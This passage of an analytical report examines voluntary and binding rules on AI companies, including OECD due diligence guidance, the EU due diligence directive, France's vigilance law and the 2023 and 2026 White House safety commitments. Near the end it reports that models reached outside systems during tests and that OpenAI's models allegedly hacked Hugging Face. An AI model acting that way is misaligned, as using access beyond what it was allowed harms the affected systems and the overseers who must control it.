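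Nowak and van Veen (2026), who filed the complaint, include the Principles among the "legal standards corporations are bound by" in *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue*. This overstates their case, since the Principles create no new legal obligations. Nowak and van Veen also cite a 2025 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice recognised that climate change can impair human rights. The opinion concerns the obligations of states, so it does not settle what a company must do.

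The experts' next step would be to send OpenAI an allegation letter asking how its emissions relate to its human rights responsibilities, though they do not have to send one. They could also write to the US government, publish the correspondence and state their own view. OpenAI would not have to answer, and the experts cannot fine it, order it to cut emissions or compel it to hand over documents.

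ClientEarth says that support from the experts would give it a new tool against AI companies in courts around the world. There is a precedent in a 2021 case against Shell, in which a Dutch court relied on the Principles to interpret the company's duty of care under national law and ordered it to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024 but accepted that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. An opinion on OpenAI in the complainants' favour would therefore help them in court only if a judge was willing to use it in applying a national law.

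A California law, SB 253, may provide some of the missing figures sooner. It was due to begin taking effect in November 2026, and it requires companies that do business in the state and have over $1 billion in revenue to report the emissions from their operations and energy use, including emissions outside California. In August, Fortune's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun measuring its footprint to comply and that OpenAI was coordinating with its data centre partners.

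## The OECD Guidelines and their complaint system

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations from governments to companies on responsible conduct. They cover human rights, employment, the environment, bribery and taxation, among other subjects. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted them in 1976 and last revised them in 2023. Their human rights recommendations follow the UN Guiding Principles, but each adhering government must also run an office where people can complain about a company.

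### What governments promise

This office is the National Contact Point, which promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints under them. Adhering governments have had to set one up since the 2000 revision, according to Global NAPs' *OECD National Contact Points (NCPs)*. Fifty-two countries now have one, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct*.

Following the Guidelines and taking part in a complaint are both voluntary for companies, but the offices are required to handle complaints, as OECD Watch's *Complaints* (2024) explains. OECD Watch is a network of campaign groups that monitors the Guidelines and advises complainants.

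The Guidelines apply to multinationals that operate in or from an adhering country. The United States adheres, so the Guidelines cover an American developer's business at home and abroad. China does not adhere, but the Guidelines still apply to what a Chinese developer does in an adhering country such as Germany. A company's first duty is to obey the law of the country it operates in, but the Guidelines may set a higher standard than that law.

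In the 2023 revision, governments recommended that companies carry out due diligence on harm connected with technological innovation. A company that develops a new technology, or a new application of an existing one, should try to anticipate the problems it could cause. According to the OECD, the Guidelines also cover the sale, licensing and use of technology, so a developer's responsibility does not end when a customer starts using its model. But the revision did not specify what due diligence on an AI model would involve.

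### The 2026 guidance for AI companies

The OECD (2026) supplied the details in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which it approved in January 2026 and released in February at the AI Impact Summit in India. All OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance, according to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The guidance is also voluntary. The OECD presents the recommended actions as examples, not a checklist, and warns companies not to treat them as a blueprint for complying with the law.

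The OECD sorts companies into three groups by what they do:

- suppliers of AI inputs, such as data, labelling, code, computing power, chips and capital
- companies that design, build, test, release or operate AI systems
- companies that use AI systems in their own business, such as banks and manufacturers

A frontier developer mainly builds and operates AI systems, but it may also design chips or use its own models to run its offices. The OECD expects it to adapt its due diligence to each activity.

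The due diligence process has six steps. The actions in the table are a small selection from the OECD's examples.

| Step | What a developer should do | Example of an action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed responsible conduct in policies and management | Commit to the OECD's standards and put senior managers in charge of meeting them | Set risk thresholds that trigger deeper checks |
| 2. Identify and assess harm | Find out where its systems could do harm and study the most serious risks first | Screen every new AI system with a questionnaire and escalate those that show signs of high risk |
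| 3. Stop, prevent and reduce harm | End activities that cause harm and plan how to prevent more | Train a smaller model if it is not confident that it can make the planned one safe |
| 4. Track results | Check whether its precautions work | Have an outside auditor review whether it has kept its own commitments |
| 5. Communicate | Tell the public and the people affected what it found and did | Publish details of its red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave |
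| 6. Provide remedy | Help to put right harm that it caused or contributed to | Pay compensation for lost earnings or medical costs |

The most demanding recommendation, under step 3, is that a developer should stop developing and deploying a system if significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already happening, and not resume until it can manage the risk. The OECD sets no threshold for "significant", and no one outside the company is responsible for deciding when the condition is met, so a developer could accept the recommendation in full and never find a reason to stop.

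The developer of a general-purpose model may have thousands of business customers, so the OECD, like the Guiding Principles, recommends starting with the most serious risks. The developer ranks these risks by how likely the harm is, how grave it is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. It might flag sales to certain kinds of customer and hold them until its staff have checked the buyer. It shouldn't ignore a very severe harm just because the harm is unlikely, or a mild one just because something worse is possible, and it should be able to show that it is monitoring both.

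The OECD uses the same categories as the Guiding Principles for a company's part in a harm: causing it, contributing to it, or being directly linked to it. In one of its scenarios, a company designs a system that monitors workers through cameras, emails and chat messages and flags negative remarks about their employer. The company sells the system to a warehouse operator that has reportedly been fined for union busting. The operator uses it to identify workers it believes are organising a union, and dismisses them. The OECD considers that the developer contributed to this harm because the system's intended use made harm likely, its design lacked safeguards, and the customer's record was a warning.

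In a variation on the scenario, a university obtains the same system for a productivity study and secretly uses it on its own staff. The developer did not substantially facilitate the harm, because it had no comparable reason to expect the misuse. If a developer sells to police forces or large employers, its sales records could therefore be used against it, since they show what it knew about the buyer.

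After a sale, the developer can still put pressure on a customer by withholding updates, support or access to its servers. It gives up much of this power if it lets customers download the model and run it themselves. The OECD accepts that licence terms may also be hard to enforce on downloadable models, and it suggests that developers consider releasing them gradually as evidence about the risks emerges.

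Customers are supposed to put pressure on developers too. The OECD says that developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, may be "control points", meaning a few companies with which very many others do business. Customers can save effort by checking whether the developer does proper due diligence instead of examining everyone in the supply chain. But the OECD admits that there are so few of these developers that leaving one may be impossible. A hospital that finds its supplier's due diligence inadequate can complain, but the supplier may pay little attention if the hospital has no alternative.

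### One framework for many rules

The OECD's main argument for the guidance is that companies face too many separate rules on AI risk. Governments and standards bodies define risk management differently, and a developer that sells in twenty countries could have to run several overlapping procedures. The OECD offers one process, with a table for each step that lists the matching provisions in other frameworks. These include the EU's AI Act, Korean law, American and international technical standards, and the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, whose reporting system the OECD runs. A developer that already follows some of these frameworks can use the tables to see what it has covered and what is missing.

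The OECD did not tie the process to a fixed list of risks, so that it would work across countries. It says this "risk-agnostic" approach will also keep the guidance from going out of date.

OECD Watch called the result disappointing. Its members had worked for two years with unions and other campaigners to get the strongest possible text. They wanted it to list, with examples, the harm AI does to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. They also criticised the OECD for not discussing governments as users of AI, especially repressive ones that might misuse it, and for not describing the gaps in other AI laws and standards.

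The criticism is partly fair. The OECD does give examples of high-risk uses, such as weapons development, policing, border control, hiring and chatbots that give mental health advice to children. It also advises companies to avoid contributing to the use of AI against peaceful protest, and to consider leaving countries where they cannot respect human rights. But these points are scattered through a long document, and a developer that would rather not consider a particular risk can say that the OECD left the choice to it. A complainant would find it easier to argue that a company should have foreseen a harm if governments had already listed it.

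The OECD's own tables support OECD Watch's view of the gaps in other standards. They match 18 frameworks to the step on policies and management but only seven to the step on remedy. Neither the AI Act nor the G7 code is among the seven. The OECD does state that other frameworks deal less fully with remedy and with consulting the people affected, but it doesn't name them.

The OECD promised an online tool for 2026, meant to make the guidance more specific by covering new frameworks and particular uses of AI. OECD Watch hoped it would cover the leading risks. The Australian National Contact Point's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) gave a launch date between 29 June and 3 July.

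The tool does not appear to have launched by early December. The OECD released a different tool, which compares due diligence policies in general, on 1 July (OECD's *Global* (2026)). It covers 20 policies and shows how each deals with the six steps, according to the Croatian National Contact Point's *OECD Launches New Tool for Comparing Due Diligence Policies* (2026). That could help a company's lawyers, but it does not cover how a developer should assess a model. In December the OECD's AI website, which published *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that month, offered an incident monitor and a catalogue of technical tools, but apparently nothing for AI due diligence.

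### A complaint from start to finish

The OECD says National Contact Points can use the AI guidance when they decide complaints, and OECD Watch has urged campaigners to cite it. Any interested party can file a complaint, including a community, union or campaign group (UK National Contact Point's *Make a complaint about a multinational enterprise*). The complaint goes to the National Contact Point in a country where the company operates or is based. If several Contact Points are involved, they coordinate first. In the OECD's warehouse scenario, the dismissed workers could complain about the developer as well as their employer.

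The office then makes an initial assessment to decide only whether the issues merit further examination. Accepting a complaint does not mean the company has broken the Guidelines, as the UK office noted when it published its *Initial assessment* (2025) of a union's complaint about a bank.

A recent Australian complaint took eight months to reach a final statement. On 28 October 2025 a man in the Philippines complained about three Australian companies connected with his former job. He alleged that they had used an improper corporate structure to employ staff there and that he had lost his job for reporting it. The Australian National Contact Point asked him twice in November for more detail and appointed an independent examiner at the end of the month. The examiner notified the companies on 9 January 2026 and had their replies by early February. One company said the man had failed his probation.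 The parties received a draft decision in May, and the National Contact Point published its *Final Statement* (2026) on 26 June.

The examiner applied six criteria:

- whether the complainant has a genuine interest in the matter
- whether the issues are material and supported by evidence
- whether the Guidelines cover the companies
- whether the companies' activities are linked to the issues
- how the complaint relates to the law and to other proceedings
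- whether considering it would serve the purposes of the Guidelines

The complaint met the first four at least in part but failed on the last two. The man had already taken the dispute to more than a dozen agencies and tribunals in the two countries. The examiner thought they were better placed to deal with it and rejected the complaint without deciding whether the companies had behaved properly.

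When an office accepts a complaint, it offers mediation, which either side can decline. The office then publishes a final statement, whether or not the two sides settle, and can include recommendations to the company. Some offices also make findings. The UK office, for example, can examine a complaint that mediation does not resolve (UK National Contact Point's *UK NCP* (2011)). Finally, the office follows up by checking what the company has done about the agreement or the recommendations.

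### If the company refuses to take part

A National Contact Point cannot make a company attend mediation, fine it or order it to pay compensation. It can publish a statement about the complaint, and some offices add a finding on whether the company followed the Guidelines, according to the Accountability Toolkit's *NCP Complaint Pathfinder*. An official finding against a company may be embarrassing enough to matter if the company depends on public contracts or cautious investors.

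*Filing a complaint at the NCP*, a guide from the international human rights federation FIDH, reports that some other offices reject a complaint when the company will not mediate, which lets the company end the process by itself. In an older assessment, SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system*, OECD Watch found that most offices were reluctant to decide whether a company had complied if it refused to cooperate, and called on them to decide anyway.

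In 2022 more offices made findings on whether companies had complied, according to OECD Watch's *Examining outcomes of complaints concluded in 2022*, and the OECD reports a further increase in 2025. The practice still varies by country, which matters for AI because most of the leading Western developers are American, and the US office has traditionally not ruled on whether a company breached the Guidelines. A developer that declined mediation there would risk little more than brief written criticism.

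### How often complaints succeed

The available success rates are low, though no single figure covers every office and year. SOMO described a study of 250 complaints over 15 years, which found that few directly helped victims. Only another 13% had any beneficial result, such as an improved company policy.

In 2018 the offices concluded 34 cases, of which 11 reached mediation and four (about 12% of the total) ended in some kind of agreement, according to OECD Watch's *Report finds only two OECD Natl. Contact Point cases brought by NGOs* (2019). In 2022, communities and campaign groups reached an agreement in only one of 23 cases (4%).

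The system has improved somewhat since. In 2024 the offices accepted the great majority of complaints from civil society and brokered three agreements, while the parties to another complaint reached one on their own (OECD Watch's *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024*). According to the OECD, the offices mediated more cases of all kinds in 2025, but a smaller share of mediations ended in agreement.

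These figures count different things, so they do not show a clear trend. On this record, a complainant has had at best roughly a one in eight chance of an agreement. Even an agreement may provide only a new company policy and nothing for the complainant.

### Complaints about technology companies

The closest precedent for an AI developer is a 2013 complaint about spyware. Privacy International and other groups complained to the UK office that Gamma International's surveillance software had been used against activists from Bahrain. The office could not establish that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it found that the company's approach to human rights fell short of the Guidelines, and it recommended changes. An office can therefore criticise a software company's due diligence without proving what a particular customer did, which would be useful in a complaint about a model that thousands of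 customers use.

In 2017 FIDH, Justice for Iran and Redress complained to the Italian office about the telecoms company Italtel's business in Iran. In 2021 Rohingya youth groups complained to the US office about Meta, over Facebook's part in the violence against Rohingya in Myanmar. The office was still considering that complaint in late 2022. Meta also trains large AI models, but the complaint concerned its social network.

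No developer appears to have faced a complaint about a frontier model, though an office might have handled one without naming the company, as the Australian office did with the three companies in its case. The groups ClientEarth and Leitmotiv took their complaint about OpenAI's emissions to UN experts instead of a National Contact Point.

AI came up in the Australian case only as a drafting tool. The complainant had cited paragraphs of the Guidelines that do not exist, and the examiner suspected that he had used a chatbot to help write some of his submissions. The complainant said he had used drafting tools to overcome limits of language and resources. The examiner made no finding on the matter.

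Future complainants may have trouble bringing complaints about harm that has not happened yet, which is the kind that worries people most about frontier models. According to FIDH, offices have rejected complaints because they concerned the possible effects of a company's plans rather than harm that had already happened. A group trying to stop the release of a model it considered dangerous could therefore have its complaint rejected at the initial assessment. But the OECD tells developers to look for potential harm before release, so such a rejection would be hard to reconcile with its guidance.

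Some large AI companies publicly support the Guidelines. The agenda for the OECD's *Global Forum on Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), a conference marking the Guidelines' fiftieth anniversary, listed human rights managers from Google and Amazon among the speakers. Speaking at a conference is the lowest grade of evidence, and nobody seems to have traced a frontier developer's decision about a model to the Guidelines or to a complaint under them.

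## The EU law that makes due diligence compulsory

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will require very large companies to look for, prevent and repair harm to people and the environment, in their own business and among their business partners. The EU adopted it in June 2024 and cut it back in February 2026, before any company had to comply. It now applies from 26 July 2029. It will cover any AI developer that is large enough, although it is not specific to AI.

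A directive is addressed to EU governments, which must each write it into national law, in this case by 26 July 2028. Companies will then have to comply with the national version.

### From recommendation to duty

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on corporate sustainability due diligence* (2024) names the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines as its models and adopts the OECD's six steps. The Directive requires governments to make companies do what the OECD recommends. A company must also run a complaints procedure, keep evidence of its due diligence for at least five years and, unless it already reports under the EU's sustainability reporting rules, publish an annual statement.

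The law requires a company to take "appropriate measures", meaning steps that can deal with the harm effectively, suit its severity and likelihood, and are reasonably available to the company. It does not require the company to guarantee that no harm occurs, so a developer that looked properly for harms and missed one would not have broken the law.

The Directive is narrower than the Guiding Principles in some respects. An annex lists the rights it protects, including privacy, fair working conditions and equal treatment in employment. Other rights count only under extra conditions, including that the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk. A company must remedy harm it caused alone or jointly, but remedying harm caused only by its business partner is voluntary.

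The Directive differs most from its models in enforcement. An OECD National Contact Point can only invite a company to mediation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026), the consolidated text that includes the cuts, requires each country to have a supervisory authority that can demand information, investigate, order a company to stop a breach and fine it. Anyone with objective reasons to suspect a breach can report it to the authority, which must assess the report and explain its decision. A person with a legitimate interest in the matter can challenge that decision in court.

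### What the 2026 amendment removed

The law's scope had been narrowing since its first draft. In 2021 the European Parliament wanted it to cover all large companies, all listed companies and smaller ones in high-risk sectors, according to *EU Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence (CSDDD)* (2024). The Commission's proposal a year later set thresholds of 500 employees and €150 million in turnover. The adopted text raised these to 1,000 employees and €450 million, and the amendment, part of a package called Omnibus I, raised both again.

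| Rule | 2024 text | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Maximum fine | Set by each country at 5% of worldwide turnover or more | 3% of worldwide turnover in every country |
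| Civil liability | Every country must let victims claim damages for a breach | Each country decides |
| Climate | Companies must adopt a transition plan | No plan required |
| Partner that will not stop serious harm | End the relationship as a last resort | Suspend it as a last resort |
| Checking whether measures work | At least once a year | At least every five years |
| Start | In stages from July 2027 | 26 July 2029 for all companies |

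For people harmed by a company, the most important change is that the EU no longer requires countries to give them a claim for damages when the company fails in its due diligence. The Directive still guarantees full compensation, at least five years to sue and a judge who can order the company to hand over evidence, but only if the country's own law makes the company liable.

In *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, Rühl (2026) urges governments to create such a rule anyway, which they remain free to do, though some would have to change their law first. A law firm's analysis found Luxembourg's existing rules insufficient to guarantee civil liability, according to woxx's *« Il faut assurer l’effectivité de la directive »* (2026). The same failure by a developer could therefore lead to compensation in some EU countries but not others.

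The official reason for the cuts is competitiveness. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), the amending law, cites a report on the European economy that called the due diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden". The preamble also argues that the largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers and the most money to spend on due diligence. Lawmakers also worried that large customers would pass the work down to smaller firms outside the law by sending them questionnaires. A company may now ask a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere.

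Critics object that the new thresholds exempt most of the companies the 2024 text would have covered, which the Commission had put at about 6,000 from the EU and 900 from other countries. The amending law's preamble gives no new count, but the critics are almost certainly right, because far more companies have between 1,000 and 5,000 employees than have more than 5,000. The argument about influence is also weaker for AI than for clothing or cars. A small developer can sell a surveillance tool to a police force, and the harm depends on what the tool does rather than on the developer's size.

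The Commission must report by July 2031 on whether to restore the earlier thresholds of 1,000 employees and €450 million, and whether high-risk sectors need their own rules.

### Suppliers, customers and the "chain of activities"

A company's duties extend to business partners in its "chain of activities", a term the Directive defines much more broadly for suppliers than for customers.

On the supply side, the chain covers partners whose work relates to producing the company's goods or providing its services. The definition lists design, extraction, manufacture, supply and "the development of the product or the service", among other activities. The chain also includes indirect partners, such as a supplier's own suppliers. Ropes & Gray's *European Commission Publishes FAQs on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* gives the Commission's example of a car manufacturer, whose chain includes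 the tyre producer and the producer of the rubber in the tyres.

A firm that labels training data for a developer easily fits this definition, because labelling is part of developing a model. If the firm passes the work to a subcontractor that underpays its staff, the subcontractor is in the chain too. The companies that make the developer's chips and mine the minerals in them are very probably in it as well. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) says the Directive could require AI providers to check the environmental practices of data centre operators and hardware manufacturers.

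It is less certain that the law covers energy. The definition does not name electricity, but its list of activities is not exhaustive, and a model cannot run without power. A gas plant built to supply one data centre would be hard to exclude, especially if its fumes harmed the neighbours' health, a harm the annex covers. A general complaint about a developer's contribution to climate change, like the one against OpenAI, would have a weaker legal basis now that the EU has dropped the climate plans.

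On the customer side, the chain covers only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company or on its behalf. The Commission's example is a shop that sells a manufacturer's clothes. The preamble to the 2024 text excludes downstream activities related to a company's services. Most developers sell access to a model as a service, so their customers are outside the chain. Even if a downloadable model counts as a product, a customer who only uses it is also outside the chain, because using a model is not distributing it.

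Under the Guiding Principles, Alder, the invented developer whose model a ministry secretly uses on journalists' phone calls, should press the ministry to stop. The Directive's rules on business partners do not require this, because the ministry is a user. The University of Oslo's *Sustainability Check* calls this limit a shortcoming, particularly for technology companies, because products such as surveillance tools do much of their harm after the sale. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD downstream impacts of technology*, a campaign paper, called for duties that extend to how a product is used and gave generative AI tools as one example.

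BSR, which advises technology companies, thinks the law reaches further than this. A company must also examine its own operations, and BSR argues that these include how it designs an AI system and whether it sells surveillance software to a buyer likely to persecute people with it. The text gives this reading some support by directing companies to consider risks from their products and services, and to change their "design and distribution practices" where necessary. On BSR's reading, Alder would have to assess the sale before signing but would have no duty to police the ministry afterwards.

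BSR's reading is convincing for harm that a developer could foresee when it designed or sold the model. It is much less convincing for misuse that begins later, because the limits on the downstream chain would have no purpose if "own operations" included everything customers do. The Commission could settle some of this in its guidelines, most of which are due by July 2027. Accountancy Europe's *Open Public Consultation on the CSDDD Guidelines* (2026) shows that the Commission was still consulting on them in August.

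### Does the law cover a US developer?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a useful test case because it publishes detailed accounts. Its annual report for 2024 lists revenue of $350 billion and about 183,000 employees.

Alphabet is an American company, so the main test for whether the law covers it is whether the whole group's turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. The test for non-EU companies does not count employees, because the definition of an employee comes from EU law and would be hard to apply abroad. Alphabet does not report its EU turnover, but its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa was about $102 billion. If EU countries accounted for only a tenth of that, its EU turnover would be about $10 billion, several times the threshold.

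The law covers a company only if it passes the threshold in two consecutive financial years. Because the law starts in mid-2029, the relevant years will fall between 2026 and 2028, so the 2024 accounts are only a guide to which companies it will cover. Alphabet would fall outside the law only if its EU sales collapsed. Based on its 2024 revenue, its maximum fine would be about $10.5 billion.

Alphabet's advertising business alone is large enough to bring it under the law. It is less clear whether the law covers companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell AI. Such a developer needs more than €1.5 billion in EU sales to be covered. That means worldwide revenue of more than €15 billion if it makes a tenth of its sales in the EU, or more than €7.5 billion if it makes a fifth there.

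To decide such a case, an authority would need the developer's EU revenue for two full years. The "annualised" revenue that AI companies announce would not be enough, because they calculate it by multiplying revenue from a recent month or quarter. The authority would also need to know how the accounts treat sales through partners. If a German bank uses a developer's model through another company's cloud service, the developer may record the bank's whole payment or only its own share as revenue, and it may or may not attribute that revenue to Germany.

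The law also covers companies that earn more than €75 million in EU royalties from franchises or licences and have more than €275 million in EU turnover, if they and their partners share a common identity and uniform business methods. An ordinary licence to use a model does not involve either.

Outsiders may not have to work out for themselves which non-EU companies the law covers. National authorities will exchange turnover figures, and their European network must publish an indicative list of these companies.

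The thresholds are more lenient for European developers than for American ones. A French developer with 2,000 employees and €3 billion in revenue would be exempt because it has too few staff, while an American rival of the same size would be covered if it made more than half of its sales in the EU. This case is realistic because AI companies earn a lot of revenue per employee.

American opposition has continued since the cuts. In August, Abdulla reported that the US government wants the EU to stop applying the law to American companies (*US wants EU CSDDD to apply only to EU firms*, 2026). In November, business groups told Senate leaders that the law threatened the American economy and US sovereignty (US Chamber of Commerce, *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD*, 2026). According to García Esteban, the EU has already promised in a trade deal with Washington that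 the law will not unduly restrict transatlantic trade (*EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed*, 2026). García Esteban adds that new Chinese rules restrict the supply chain information that companies need to comply, which could make it especially hard to trace the parts in a data centre. Because the law does not start until 2029, it could change again before developers have to obey it.

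### What happened under the French law

France has had a similar law since 2017, so its record is the best available guide to what a compulsory rule might achieve. Its duty of vigilance applies to companies based in France that have at least 5,000 employees there, or 10,000 worldwide, counting those of their subsidiaries. Each company must publish and carry out a plan that maps its risks, assesses its subsidiaries and regular suppliers, and sets out what it will do about those risks.

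Courts enforce the French law, which has no regulator. A union or campaign group with a legitimate interest sends the company a formal notice and, after three months, can ask a court to order it to comply. Victims can also sue for damages. Parliament had wanted fines, but France's Constitutional Council struck them out because the law described companies' duties too vaguely to justify punishment.

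Most companies published plans. In 2021, four years after the law passed, the campaign groups Sherpa and CCFD-Terre Solidaire identified 263 companies that they believed it covered and found that 44 had no published plan. Their count does not show whether conditions improved at any supplier.

The courts have also concentrated on the plans. In December 2023 a Paris court ruled against the postal group La Poste in a case a union brought over the treatment of subcontracted workers. It ordered La Poste to draw up a more precise risk map, use that map to guide its checks on subcontractors, consult unions on a system for raising concerns and publish a proper account of its monitoring. It declined to impose the specific protective measures the union wanted. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2025.

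The judgment proves that La Poste had to rewrite its plan because of the law. No one can show a similar connection for the Guiding Principles in the Microsoft case. But a better plan does not by itself change what a company does, and other claimants did not get as far as those in the La Poste case. Campaigners took TotalEnergies to court in 2019 over an oil project in Uganda and Tanzania, and spent years arguing over which court should hear the case. In 2023 a judge found their claims inadmissible, partly because the claims had changed since the formal notice.

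No French court appears to have ordered a frontier developer to do anything under this law, and the leading American developers are based outside its reach. It could still help the people who label data for French companies. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that the French law and a similar German one could improve monitoring of working conditions and environmental damage in AI supply chains, but both may need adapting because they were written for multinationals in general.

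France may now have to weaken its law. On most of the main steps, the amended Directive forbids EU countries from setting general due diligence duties that differ from its own, and it allows countries with older laws to narrow them to match. Countries do not have to copy the rules on civil liability exactly, so France can keep the right to sue.

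## Promises made to the White House in 2023 and 2026

AI companies have made two broad sets of safety promises to the White House, one under President Biden in 2023 and one under President Trump in 2026. Although these are promises to one government rather than international norms, the 2023 set contributed to later international texts. The Biden administration wanted to work with allies on an international framework, and the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul pledges of 2024 address many of the same topics. Researchers have measured compliance with the 2023 promises unusually closely.

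### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the promises in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
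- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model
- reward outsiders who find vulnerabilities
- develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about the technology

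The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company behind the frontier could have launched a new model without taking on any of these duties. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues took effect. The promises have outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which has since been revoked.

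### How companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had published about their own conduct. The White House text did not specify what would count as keeping a promise, so the researchers took 30 passages from it and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator. For example, they split the promise about risks to society into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point for an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the passage described.

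The researchers used only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers, model documentation and safety policies. They searched by hand, then used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to find documents they had missed. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis, partly for fairness, since each company could then control its score by deciding what to publish.

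OpenAI came first with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple came last with 13%, or four indicators, though it had joined only five months before evidence collection ended. The average was 53%. The six highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Companies that joined earlier tended to score higher.

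The companies did worst by far on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. Some of those had good reasons, since a company may not want thieves to learn how it guards its weights, and several of the 16 mostly don't develop models. Results were better on the other promises, with at least one company getting full marks on six of the eight, and no company scoring zero on three of them.

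Wang and colleagues found a basic flaw in the design of the promises: the White House created no mechanism to monitor them or to tell the public what companies had done. More than two years later, outsiders still had to work this out from whatever the companies chose to publish. The researchers recommended that future promises be more precise, fit each company's business and require evidence that the public can verify, such as a transparency report after six months.

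### Why the scores do not establish cause

A score based on disclosure can understate or overstate what a company did. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could fulfill the other seven privately and score zero on them. A company could also earn a point for a practice it already had, because the Perplexity searches covered the period from the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first promises. For example, OpenAI published an account of outside testing of GPT-4 in March 2023.

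The study also had no comparison group, because all 16 companies had made the promises. To estimate the promises' effect, researchers would need to score the same companies on their practices before July 2023, and score similar companies that never signed, such as the French developer Mistral. The high scores of the Frontier Model Forum's members are weak evidence for an effect. These companies built some of the most capable models and already had large safety teams, so they would probably have had more to publish than Apple or Adobe even without the promises.

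Wang and colleagues left open whether the promises caused the companies' actions, and they recommended transparency reports partly to clarify what companies would have done anyway. The 2023 promises therefore receive the middle grade of evidence, for published documents and procedures, though the White House may have had little influence even on those.

### The accord of September 2026

The second set of promises followed a series of security incidents. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, and some developers called for slower development of frontier models. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All of these companies except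 xAI had also made the 2023 promises. Microsoft and Amazon had joined in 2023 but did not sign the accord.

The accord fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of its text, which asks each company for "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
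2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

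The accord addresses part of the criticism of the 2023 promises. It applies mainly to companies that train frontier models, and it gives an internal team, an auditor and a board committee the job of checking. But the auditor assesses only whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. None of the four points requires a company to publish the results, and none covers the security of model weights, where companies had scored worst.

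Companies face no penalty for breaking the accord. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced an enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

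A developer can still face claims under other laws. OpenAI is defending a class action in California over an incident in which its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The claim relies on a state law against unauthorised computer access and does not depend on the accord.

### The first deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. The White House also has an AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for its work. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. The task force also told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force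 starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies and agreed on a timetable, which the White House published that evening.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
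| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is complying |

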